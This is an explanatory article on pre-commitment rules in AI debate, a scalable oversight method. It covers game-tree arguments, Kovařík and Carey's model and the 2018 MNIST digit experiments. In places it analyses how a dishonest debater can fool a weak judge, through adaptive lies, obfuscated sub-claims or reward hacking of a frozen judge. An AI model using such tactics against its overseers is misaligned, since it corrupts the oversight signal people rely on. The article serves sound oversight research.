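# Pre-commitment in AI debate: why debaters fix their answers before showing evidence, and what changes when they do not

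## How AI debate works, and when a debater names its answer

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and each is rewarded for winning the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system.

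Pre-commitment is an optional rule in AI debate. Each debater names its answer before anyone shows evidence and cannot change it afterwards. Several other rules are similar, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a debate runs.

### What a supervisor can learn from two opposed experts

Training on human feedback works when a person can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well a person can do this. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Demonstrating a backflip in the robot's own body is much harder, but a person can watch the robot try one and score the attempt. In other tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, and someone would then have to point that out. Debate continues this process until the remaining disagreement is small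 enough for a human to settle.

In the paper's example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer, so the traveller leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller has compared only two places and followed one dispute about a passport, without surveying every possible destination. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury.

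*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent, hypothetical example in which the opponent greatly reduces the judge's work. An AI system, again called Alice, has carried out a social science project too large for a person to audit. One of the project's claims holds only if most of the published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so Alice has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those Alice counts as supportive, so his chance of picking a mislabelled one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four. Repeated runs bring the chance of catching her close to certainty. In the simplest version, the human only has to check the paper Bob picked.

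All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat it as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, say more exactly that a false claim fails if the other debater can rebut it in a way that the judge finds convincing. A lie can therefore survive if the refutation exists but takes too long to find, which Li and colleagues discuss as the obfuscated arguments problem, or if the opponent finds it but the judge doesn't believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worry that a capable debater could learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs.

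### The five steps of the original game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version of debate like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge sees the answers and the statements and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

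The judge also needs instructions, for instance to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.

Debaters give their answers in step 2, before any argument. After training, the system can stop there and output its answer, because the debate's purpose was to supply a training signal. The measure that matters in the end is therefore selection accuracy, or how often a debater commits to the true answer. A judge who reaches the right verdict in every debate is of limited use if the debaters keep opening with wrong answers.

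The five steps don't explicitly ban changing an answer, but the paper's account of good play implies one. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues think Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer. They made the ban a hard rule in their experiment with images of handwritten digits, where they use the word "precommit".

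Irving and colleagues deliberately let both debaters give the same answer, which is easy to overlook because courtroom and school debates always have two sides. They did not want to reward an agent for fooling a human, and they hoped that two well-trained debaters would both tell the truth and compete over who could support it better. This works as long as the judge picks a debater. In most later experiments with text, the judge only picks an answer, so the judge would have nothing to decide if both debaters gave the same one.

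### Game trees and optimal play

Arguments about debate rules usually assume that both sides play as well as possible. In a very small example debate, Alice has to defend the answer "yes, a loaded truck can cross this bridge". She can open with the inspection certificate or an engineer's load calculation. Bob can then reply once, either by showing a photograph of rust or by pointing out that the certificate has expired.

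Suppose Alice opens with the certificate. The judge would then side with her 90% of the time if Bob shows the rust, but only 20% if he mentions the expiry date. If she opens with the load calculation, the judge would side with her 70% of the time if Bob shows the rust and 80% if he mentions the date.

These four possible debates, drawn as branches from a common starting point, make up the game tree. To find optimal play, start at the ends and work backwards. After the certificate, Bob would mention the date and leave Alice with 20%. After the load calculation, he would show the rust and leave her with 70%. So Alice opens with the calculation, and the value of the game to her is

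$$\max\{\min(0.9,\ 0.2),\ \min(0.7,\ 0.8)\} = 0.7.$$

The 90% branch is the best outcome in the whole tree, but Bob would never let her reach it.

The judge in this example sees one path, the calculation and then the rust. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, and they compare it to the board game Go. A novice who can't tell whether an opening move was good can still count the score at the end of a game between two experts, and that score is evidence about the moves that led to it. They also think debates can be short because a debate follows only one branch of an argument that would usually cover many if written out at length.

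They make the point formally by replacing the human with a simple algorithm *H* that returns true or false. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question *q* if there is a statement *x* such that *H* accepts it whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

$$\exists x\ \forall y.\ H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

More turns add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play before a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe this class is far larger than what such a judge could solve alone. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and cannot show that people are good enough judges.

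When both debaters speak at once, working backwards through a game tree is no longer enough. The usual substitute is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result, that honest play is a dominant strategy under their rules, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Their proof covers problems that break down into sub-claims, where the conclusion does not depend on any single one.

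The tree depends on whether debaters can change their answers. If Alice could switch to "no" after hearing Bob, the bridge example would need extra branches at every point where she might switch.

### Judges, and the comparison with a single adviser

Experimenters usually report judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the true answer. To know whether the second debater helped, they need to compare that accuracy with a baseline. In one baseline, the judge answers with no help. In another, called consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it.

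Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The consultant must defend an assigned answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the judge can ask questions. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound right, even when they are false.

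Because of the even split, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores exactly 50%, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspect that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose its own side. Such a judge would then be right as often as the consultant, but would also repeat all its mistakes.

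Judges differ in whether they learn during the experiment. A frozen judge stays the same while the debaters optimise against it. In the 2018 digit game, the judge was an image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels and then frozen while the players searched for the best pixels to show it. A trained judge learns from the debates that the rules produce, so it can adapt to evidence selected by someone with a motive. Irving and colleagues rejected joint training of judge and debaters as a test of debate because it requires the true answers, and debate is for cases where nobody has them. But a frozen judge keeps its blind spots, and debaters may find them. Raising one's reward through the judge's errors instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking. Rules that work well with one kind of judge could easily do worse with the other.

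### What the rules have to settle about answers

In most text debates, the experimenter picks the answer each debater defends. Michael and colleagues took reading comprehension questions with one correct and one incorrect option and randomly assigned each human debater one of them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues did the same with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and Carro and colleagues still assigned true and false statements in 2026. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also assigned answers in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but they trained their debaters through self-play, where a model improves by competing against itself. An assigned answer is as fixed as a pre-committed one, but the debater didn't choose it and may believe it is false.

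Kenton and colleagues (2024) also studied open debate, in which only one debater chooses its answer. This debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and the other automatically gets the opposite one. The researchers left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer.

A debater can name its answer before the evidence, along with it, or after the judge has seen everything. In a free-form debate, a debater's answer can depend on what has already been revealed. One version of the 2018 digit experiment worked this way. The liar, the player assigned to defend a falsehood, never had to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one.

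The order in which debaters name their answers can also matter. Bob had already heard Alaska when he said Bali. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous turns as one way to remove an advantage of order, and many text debates use them. In those debates, though, the debaters present their arguments simultaneously, already knowing which answer the other will defend.

Finally, some debates don't require the opponent to give an answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic argues that it is wrong, without having to offer another solution. A frozen judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can either agree or disagree with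 the proposed answer, and both debaters can win or both can lose. The critic can't switch sides later, so it still makes a kind of commitment, to a verdict on someone else's answer.

The table shows four of the main designs. It uses the pre-commitment version of the digit game, and the last column describes the two-turn game between a generator and a critic.

| | 2018 digit game | Assigned-answer text debate | Open debate | Generator and critic |
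|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks each answer? | The honest player has the true digit; the liar can pick any false one | The experimenter | The protagonist picks; the opponent gets the other answer | The generator |
| When does the judge's evidence start? | After both have named a digit | After both have an answer | After both have an answer | With the generator's solution, which includes its answer |
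| Does the opponent know the answer before choosing its own? | Yes, the liar can see the true digit | Neither side chooses | The opponent does not choose | The critic reads the full solution before replying |
| Can both defend the same answer? | No | No | No | The critic has no answer to defend |
| Can an answer change? | No | No | No | No, the generator has no second turn |
| Does the opponent need its own answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

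The two middle columns are more similar than they look, because Kenton and colleagues (2024) reused their assigned-answer debates for the open version instead of running new ones. They asked the debater model the question directly, then labelled as protagonist whichever side was defending the answer the model had given.

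## Why a false answer is harder to defend once it is fixed

In the 2018 digit game, the liar could defend any of the nine false digits, and pre-commitment took none of them away. Irving and colleagues still expected the rule to hurt the liar, because a liar who has already named a digit can't adapt the lie to the moves that follow. They give this reason in a single sentence without a proof. The proof is short, and it needs these premises:

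- The honest player knows the true answer and defends it.
- The liar has to defend some false answer.
- The judge scores each answer on the evidence shown, and the answer with the higher score wins.
- The judge gives the same scores to the same evidence, with or without pre-commitment.
- Both sides play as well as possible.

### One lie for every reply, or a new lie for each

Suppose a judge has to name the animal in a photograph that only the debaters can see. The animal is a fox. The honest player can show the judge one detail, either the eye or the muzzle. Foxes have slit pupils like a cat's and a long muzzle like a dog's, so each detail also supports a wrong answer. These are the judge's scores:

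| | Honest player shows the eye (x) | Honest player shows the muzzle (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox (true) | 40 | 40 |
| Cat (lie A) | 50 | 10 |
| Dog (lie B) | 10 | 50 |

A liar who can wait for the honest player's evidence before answering wins by 50 to 40 whether the honest player shows the eye or the muzzle. The liar says "cat" after seeing the eye and "dog" after seeing the muzzle.

A liar who has to answer first always loses, because the honest player can then choose evidence against that answer. The honest player can show the muzzle if the liar said "cat" or the eye if the liar said "dog", and wins by 40 to 10 either way.

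To put this in symbols, let *t* be the true answer, *ℓ* a lie, *h* the honest player's evidence and *S*(*a*, *h*) the judge's score for answer *a* on that evidence. A committed liar can force a win if there is one lie that beats the truth whatever the honest player shows:

$$\exists \ell\ \forall h.\quad S(\ell, h) > S(t, h).$$

A free-form liar needs less. For each thing the honest player might show, there only has to be some lie that beats the truth:

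$$\forall h\ \exists \ell.\quad S(\ell, h) > S(t, h).$$

The first condition implies the second. If one lie wins against all evidence, then that same lie is available as the winning lie against each particular piece of evidence. The reverse doesn't hold, as the fox shows. In terms of the liar's winning margin, *D*(*ℓ*, *h*) = *S*(*ℓ*, *h*) − *S*(*t*, *h*), the same fact is

$$\max_{\ell}\min_{h} D(\ell, h)\ \le\ \min_{h}\max_{\ell} D(\ell, h).$$

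In the fox example, the left side is −30 and the right side is +10.

In longer debates, where the liar also shows evidence, pre-commitment still can never help the liar if both sides play optimally before the same fixed judge. If a committed liar can win by naming a particular lie and answering each honest move in a particular way, a liar who has not committed can make the same moves and name the same lie at the end. The honest player gains no new defence, because it knows less about what the liar will claim, and the judge sees the same evidence and gives the same scores.

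The rule stops the liar from adapting and also gives the honest player a target. In the example, the liar wins every time if it can wait until the honest player has chosen a detail, and never if it has to announce its answer first. A variation separates the two effects. If the liar had to write its answer down secretly before the honest player chose, it could not adapt, but the honest player would have no target. Neither side could do better than choosing at random, and the liar would win half the time.

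Pre-commitment changes nothing if one lie beats the truth on every piece of evidence, if the honest player has one piece of evidence that beats every lie, or if there is only one lie to choose. The two-option reading questions that Michael and colleagues used had only one false answer, so a liar could not have switched to another lie even if the rules had allowed it. Any benefit from fixing the answer on such questions would have to come from something other than preventing that switch, such as what the judge infers from a declared position or how closely the rules tie a debater to the details of its case.

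### Why no commitment means naming the lie last

Without pre-commitment, the liar in the digit game wins if any false digit gets the judge's top score. This is equivalent to letting the liar name its digit after the last pixel. Ignoring ties, the liar wins under either rule exactly when at least one false digit outscores the true one, because a liar who chooses last would name the false digit with the highest score. A suspect who can hear all of the prosecution's evidence before giving an alibi has the same advantage.

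Pre-commitment doesn't change the classifier's scores for a given set of pixels, but the winner is now the player whose named digit scores higher, and the other eight digits are ignored. Irving and colleagues describe the difference in terms of the game tree. Without pre-commitment, the liar can win with an 8 on one branch and a 9 on another. With pre-commitment, each possible lie has its own tree, and the liar has to find one it can win from the start. In their experiment, the honest player won more often with pre-commitment.

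### How a short debate can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues connect pre-commitment to their main theoretical claim, that a short debate can represent a very large tree of arguments. They write that declaring the argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover.

The holiday example is the simplest case. Suppose the judge can compare any two destinations correctly. Alice names one, and Bob then names a better one if it exists. Alice can only be sure of winning by starting with the best destination, so the judge needs to make only one comparison, even with 500 places to choose from. If Alice could change her answer after hearing Bob's, she could open with any destination and name the best one later, so the judge would learn nothing from her opening answer.

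Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. With small numbers, it works like this:

1. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.
2. She has to divide her total between the two halves, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second count is wrong, so he picks that half.
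3. She says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16.
4. She says there is one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob picks 15 to 16.
5. She says that 15 is prime. Bob picks 15, and the judge finds that it is divisible by 3.

If a total is false, at least one of the two counts that make it up must also be false. Bob can therefore choose a false count each time until the judge only has to check one number. He makes four choices for 16 numbers and about twenty for a million.

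Suppose Alice has to stick to her total of seven but can revise the counts for the halves. When Bob picks 9 to 16, she says that there are only two primes there after all, which is true, and that the lower half has five. If he had picked the lower half, she would have left the extra prime in the upper half. As in the fox example, she chooses which of two places to put the error in after seeing where Bob looks. So in this game Alice has to fix her final answer and also fix each pair of counts before Bob chooses between them.

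The result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE depends on the order of choices in the same way. Its proof uses a standard theorem of complexity theory to rewrite each problem as a statement that alternates "there is" with "for every". Alice, who argues for yes, makes the "there is" choices, and Bob makes the "for every" choices.

Changing the order of choices can change the problem. "There is a whole number at least as large as every other" is false, but "for every whole number there is one at least as large" is true. If Alice could delay a choice that comes before Bob's in the original statement, the debate might correctly answer a different question.

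In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) keep this structure, with one debater always arguing that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. The paper proves that the judge only needs to read a number of bits of the debate proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This holds for every problem in PSPACE/poly, a class slightly larger than PSPACE that allows the judge some extra advice for each input length. For an input of a million bits, the paper estimates that the judge would read around 20 bits.

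That figure is the base-2 logarithm of a million, and the theorem allows a multiple of it. If the original judge's check takes a circuit with a trillion logic gates, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 43 bits, which is still very little reading. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and most of the debate's length and difficulty falls on them.

### Kovařík and Carey's model of a separate answering phase

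Kovařík and Carey (2019) model pre-commitment mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Both debaters learn the state of the world and the question, choose their answers at the same time, and then take turns arguing. The judge divides the reward between them, and the answer of the debater with the larger share becomes the output.

Splitting the game into two phases, choosing answers and then arguing for them, makes it much easier to analyse. Once the answers are fixed, the arguing phase is a zero-sum game in which both sides can see every move, so each pair of answers has a definite value under optimal play. A debater can therefore choose an answer by comparing these values, without considering the individual arguments.

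Kovařík and Carey then study a simple version that they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Each debater can reveal *N* features and can't lie about them. The judge starts with correct probabilities for how the world might be and updates them on the revealed features, without considering why the debaters chose those ones. If the judge ends with the estimate *f̂*, and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives

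$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and the second debater receives the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants to name the value that the judge will end up believing, whether or not it is true.

The truth is the best answer if the question depends on at most *N* features. Either debater could then reveal all of them alone, and the judge would reach the true value whatever the other debater did.

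Fixing the answer can stop helping if the question depends on even one more feature than a debater can report. Suppose the question is whether all five fire exits in a building are open, and each debater can report on four things. All five are open, but the judge starts by giving each exit an independent 50% chance. One debater reports four open exits, and the other reports only irrelevant facts. The judge ends at 50%, so the best answer to commit to is "one half", although the true value is 1. In Kovařík and Carey's worst case, the judge considers the last feature so unlikely that the error reaches its maximum of 1. The liar in these cases doesn't need to adapt its answer, because the debate ends before the honest player can finish presenting the evidence.

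On some questions, the liar can waste the honest player's time even though its own answer is fixed. The liar points out an apparent problem, and the honest player has to use a turn to show why the problem doesn't matter. If each problem takes several turns to explain away, the liar can use up the debate.

The inequality from the fox example also appears in Kovařík and Carey's model, where the debater who argues second has an advantage. For instance, the judge might end at 0.3 if the debater pushing the estimate up goes first, and at 0.7 if the debater pushing it down goes first. When a coin toss decides the order, every answer from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally good for the debaters. Whatever the true value is, at least one of those answers misses it by 0.2 or more. They suggest a practical test, which is to swap the order of argument and see whether the payoffs change. If they change a lot, the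 debate is probably far from finding the truth.

This problem disappears when the features are statistically independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence regardless of what the other has shown, and there is only one best answer. On the log-odds scale, where independent evidence adds up, that answer is the judge's starting belief plus the *N* strongest points in favour minus the *N* strongest against. It can still be wrong when one side has a few strong points and the other has hundreds of weak ones, because the judge will never see most of the weak ones.

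Kovařík and Carey didn't analyse the same debates without an answering phase, so their results can't show how much pre-commitment helps. They do suggest that a debate also needs enough turns, and evidence whose effect doesn't depend heavily on who speaks last.

### Where the premises can fail

The premise of a fixed judge is probably the easiest to doubt. Irving and colleagues could guarantee it because their judge was a frozen classifier. Human judges may react to the rules as well as to the evidence. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to report how likely they thought each answer was, rather than follow a strict rule for punishing lies, partly to see how norms of judging and arguing would develop from one debate to the next.

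If the judge does react to the rules, pre-commitment can help a liar. Add a third lie to the fox example, "jackal", and suppose it scores 45 against the fox's 40 whichever detail the judge sees. A committed liar would say "jackal" and win. But suppose the judge distrusts any answer that arrives after the evidence and takes 20 points off it. A free-form liar's best late answer would score only 30 and lose. A judge trained on free-form debates could plausibly learn a discount like this, and the proof does not cover that case.

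The proof also holds only the liar to a fixed answer, while the actual rule holds both debaters to one. An honest debater who knows the truth loses nothing, since it doesn't want to change its answer, but one who is unsure does lose something. Suppose a debater is 60% confident in its answer before the debate, and the evidence would make it 90% confident in a different one. Pre-commitment makes it defend the first answer. The inequality then works against the honest debater for the same reason it worked against the liar.

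Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as a natural extension of their model, especially for questions about human preferences. Assigning answers in experiments doesn't remove this difficulty because, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out, a model assigned to the true answer may not believe it.

An honest player may also know the answer but not the right reply, because the proof shows only that a winning reply exists. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Li and colleagues note that finding a false sub-claim can take far more computation than inventing it, which matters for real debaters because their computation is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit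 this by breaking an easy question into very hard sub-claims. Fixing Alice's answer doesn't help Bob if he is certain that one of her sub-claims is false but can't tell which.

The solution is to change Bob's role. Alice still gives her yes-or-no answer before any other messages, but Bob then assigns a probability to each of her sub-claims. Alice must pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. The drawback is that Alice will also lose with some correct arguments, those in which a small change in the probabilities of the sub-claims would overturn the conclusion.

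The order of choices also matters for this game's guarantee, but here the choices are whole strategies. For every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that beats it on average. But the proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy has to be fixed first. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The dominant strategies in Li and colleagues' game don't depend on who goes first. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though their paper is purely theoretical.

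Vague answers are a more ordinary problem. In the fox example, the liar could commit to "a household pet", then say the pet is a cat if the honest player shows the eye, or a dog if the honest player shows the muzzle. Both lies fit the committed answer, so the liar can still choose between them after seeing the evidence. The digit game avoids this because its ten possible answers don't overlap. Debates in ordinary language need some other way to make answers specific.

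Many questions have more than one good answer. Kovařík and Carey allow for this by measuring how far an answer is from the truth, for instance by how disappointed someone would be with a recommended restaurant. If both debaters recommend good restaurants, it hardly matters who wins. But an honest debater choosing between two good restaurants may find one easier to defend against a bad pizzeria and the other easier to defend against a bad steakhouse, and would then prefer to hear the liar's recommendation before making its own.

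## The 2018 digit experiment, with and without commitment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran what is still the best-known direct comparison of debates with and without pre-commitment. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. Each digit has only one correct label, so a debater never has to choose between two good answers. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed, one at a time.

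When Irving and colleagues announced the work, they explained that language models were still too weak to debate in words. AI systems were also worse than people at most tasks, which made it hard to test whether a weak judge could supervise a stronger system. Hiding most of the picture from the judge avoided both problems, because the debaters then knew more than the judge and could argue by revealing pixels instead of writing sentences.

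### How the judge and the players worked

Each judge was a small convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images. The researchers copied the design from a TensorFlow tutorial and changed only the input, which became two grids, one marking which pixels were visible and the other giving their brightness. They trained one judge to recognise digits from four pixels and another from six, always picked at random from the non-black part of the picture. On new pictures with random pixels, the first judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time and the second 59.4%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

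The players were not trained. They chose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game tree by trying out many continuations. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score the full set of pixels at the end of each. It favored moves that had scored well so far but also tried some it had explored less. The player then made the move the search had tried most often.

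This produces strong but not perfect play. If a digit has 100 non-black pixels, there are about 94 million ways to reveal four of them in order, and more than 800 billion ways to reveal six. But the search could query the judge about the picture in play, so the players never had to apply what they learned from one picture to another. The researchers describe this as the limit of what well-trained debaters could do.

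### Two rules for winning, and nine games for every picture

A committed liar won if the judge scored the digit it had named above the true digit, while a free-form liar won if any false digit got the judge's top score. Suppose the picture shows a 5, and the judge's scores from the final pixels are 2.5 for the digit 8, 2.0 for 5 and 1.5 for 6. A free-form liar wins, but a committed liar wins only if it named 8, and loses if it named 6.

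In the committed version, the researchers simulated the liar's choice by playing nine games on each picture, one for each false digit, and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies won. This favors the liar, who in effect knows in advance how every lie would turn out and picks the best. It also fits the proof about the order of choices, where a committed liar needs a single lie that always wins.

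Playing nine games gave the liar another, unintended advantage. Tree search is partly random, so the honest player will sometimes lose a game it should have won, and a single loss in the nine games meant that the liar won on that picture. If the honest player should have won every game but lost one in a hundred by chance, the liar would still win on almost 9% of the pictures. To reduce this effect, the researchers played three games for each lie with different random seeds and averaged the results.

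With four pixels, the honest player won 83.8% of the time before this correction and 85.2% after it. With six pixels, the figures were 87.7% and 88.9%. The correction therefore added a little over one percentage point, far less than the difference that commitment made.

### The results by number of pixels and order of play

The results cover the 10,000 pictures in the MNIST test set, so chance variation from the choice of pictures should be around half a percentage point or less. The last column is the difference between the two win rates.

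| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, no commitment | Honest win rate, commitment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% | 32.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 18.3 |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 25.5 |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 20.0 |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% | 8.9 |
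| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% | 14.5 |

Commitment helped the honest player in every case. It cut the liar's average win rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six. It also helped more than two extra pixels did, since the honest player did better with four pixels against a committed liar than with six against an uncommitted one.

The order of play mattered much less once the liar had committed to an answer. Without commitment, the honest player gained 17.4 percentage points by moving second instead of first with four pixels (from 51.0% to 68.4%) and 14.1 points with six. With commitment, it gained only 2.9 and 3.0 points, respectively.

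The second player should have some advantage under either rule. Irving and colleagues point out that if the first player has a winning plan, the second player can use the same plan by ignoring the opponent's latest move each time. But a liar who moves last and hasn't committed to a digit can also look at the pixels already revealed, see which false digit is closest to overtaking the true one, and choose the last pixel to push that digit ahead. A committed liar can only push the digit it named. This would explain why commitment helped the honest player most when the liar had the last move.

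Without commitment, the honest player's win rate and the judge's accuracy on random pixels both measure how often the true digit gets the highest of ten scores. Compared with random pixels, debate raised this rate from 48.2% to 59.7% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 74.4% with six. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie, so pixels chosen half honestly and half dishonestly can be better evidence than random ones. In the hardest case, however, with four pixels and the liar moving last, the honest player won 51.0% of the time, less than three points above the random-pixel figure.

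The reported rise in the judge's accuracy, from 59.4% to 88.9%, compares two different measures. In a committed game, the true digit only has to beat one named rival, even if the judge prefers a third digit to both. The researchers didn't report the judge's accuracy on random pixels under this rule, so it's hard to say how much of the 29.5-point rise comes from the players' choice of pixels. They also had no consultancy condition, in which a single player would choose all the pixels. The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026) set out to add one.

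### Why the surviving lies were mostly 8s and 9s

In committed debates, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. When the judge saw six random pixels instead, its mistakes followed no obvious pattern.

Irving and colleagues think the likely reason is that players could reveal only non-black pixels. A sample game in their announcement shows how the honest player can beat other lies. The picture is a 5, and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which 5s and 6s share. The honest player replies with pixels in the top right corner, where a 5 has a stroke but most 6s don't.

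When the liar claims a 5 is an 8, the honest player has no such reply, because an 8 has strokes in nearly all the places where a 5 does. Almost any white pixel from the picture therefore fits both digits. The best evidence against an 8 would be a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules don't let the honest player reveal black pixels. So committing the liar to an 8 does little to help the honest player.

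This game inspired Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, where the world corresponds to the picture and the features to its pixels. Their debaters can report any feature, which in a picture would include the black pixels, so an honest player could point to the gap. The liar still won on 11.1% of pictures with six pixels partly because of which evidence the game allowed, and a different rule about evidence might have reduced that share more easily than extra turns.

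### What this design can't measure

The judge network received only the revealed pixels and their positions, not the players' claims. The claims mattered only afterwards, when the researchers compared the scores of the two named digits. The gain from commitment therefore came entirely from restricting the liar. A judge who knew that one player was arguing for a 6 might have asked why that player kept revealing pixels from the bottom of the picture.

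The results also can't show how much of the effect of commitment comes from the liar losing flexibility and how much from the honest player knowing which digit to beat. In each of the nine games, the search played both sides with the lie already fixed, so both effects were always present. A version with a secret commitment would have separated them, but the researchers didn't run one.

They also decided in advance which player would be honest. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. That reasoning works for the pictures on which the honest player won, but the others are harder to interpret. If an 8 beats the true 5 in some picture, a third digit might beat the 8, and the table doesn't show which answer two debaters would choose if both were free to name any digit.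 The 88.9% therefore measures how often the truth can be defended, rather than selection accuracy.

Finally, players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, so the liar could mislead only by selection. Irving and colleagues regard this restriction as essential when the judge can't see everything. They give the example of a debate about a coin toss, which is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In a debate in words, a liar could invent evidence as well as select it, and making the liar commit to an answer first would not prevent that.

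### A repetition with digits and clothes

A team at the third AI Safety Camp, where participants do AI safety research in small groups, later repeated the experiment. Like the original, it included one set of games against a committed liar and another against a free-form liar. The team also tried debates of four, six and ten pixels, and players ranging from those that moved at random to those that made 100,000 tries per move. It used a slightly different version of tree search and reported results close to those from 2018.

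Because of limited computing power, the team used only 100 pictures for the main comparison, which gives a win rate near 85% a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as commitment's in 2018, but far too imprecise to check whether the remaining advantage of moving second is really three points.

When the team varied the players' strength, weak players gained a great deal from moving second, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the search became stronger. The team guessed that looking ahead is easier for the player with fewer moves left to foresee. If that's right, part of the 17-point advantage in the 2018 free-form games came from imperfect search, and the drop to about three points may not be entirely due to the liar's loss of flexibility.

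The same team ran the games on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset in the same format with pictures of clothes and shoes instead of digits. The honest player won somewhat less often there. These pictures have many more non-black pixels, so each turn offers roughly ten times as many moves and the search covers less of the game tree.

The team also used debate to train a new classifier without any correct labels. The classifier proposed a label for a picture, a debate tested that label, and the classifier learned from it only if the label won. Its accuracy was well above the honest player's win rate in the same kind of debate, perhaps because some errors cancelled out during training. Training a classifier this way is closer to the real purpose of debate than counting wins is. But the team trained it only with free-form opponents, to keep the program simple and save computation, so the result doesn't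 show whether commitment would have produced a better classifier.

### Cats, dogs and a single pixel

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Only the two players see the photograph. They can say anything to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may reveal one pixel of the photograph per debate. The researchers suggest assigning sides at random, since otherwise both players might choose to tell the truth.

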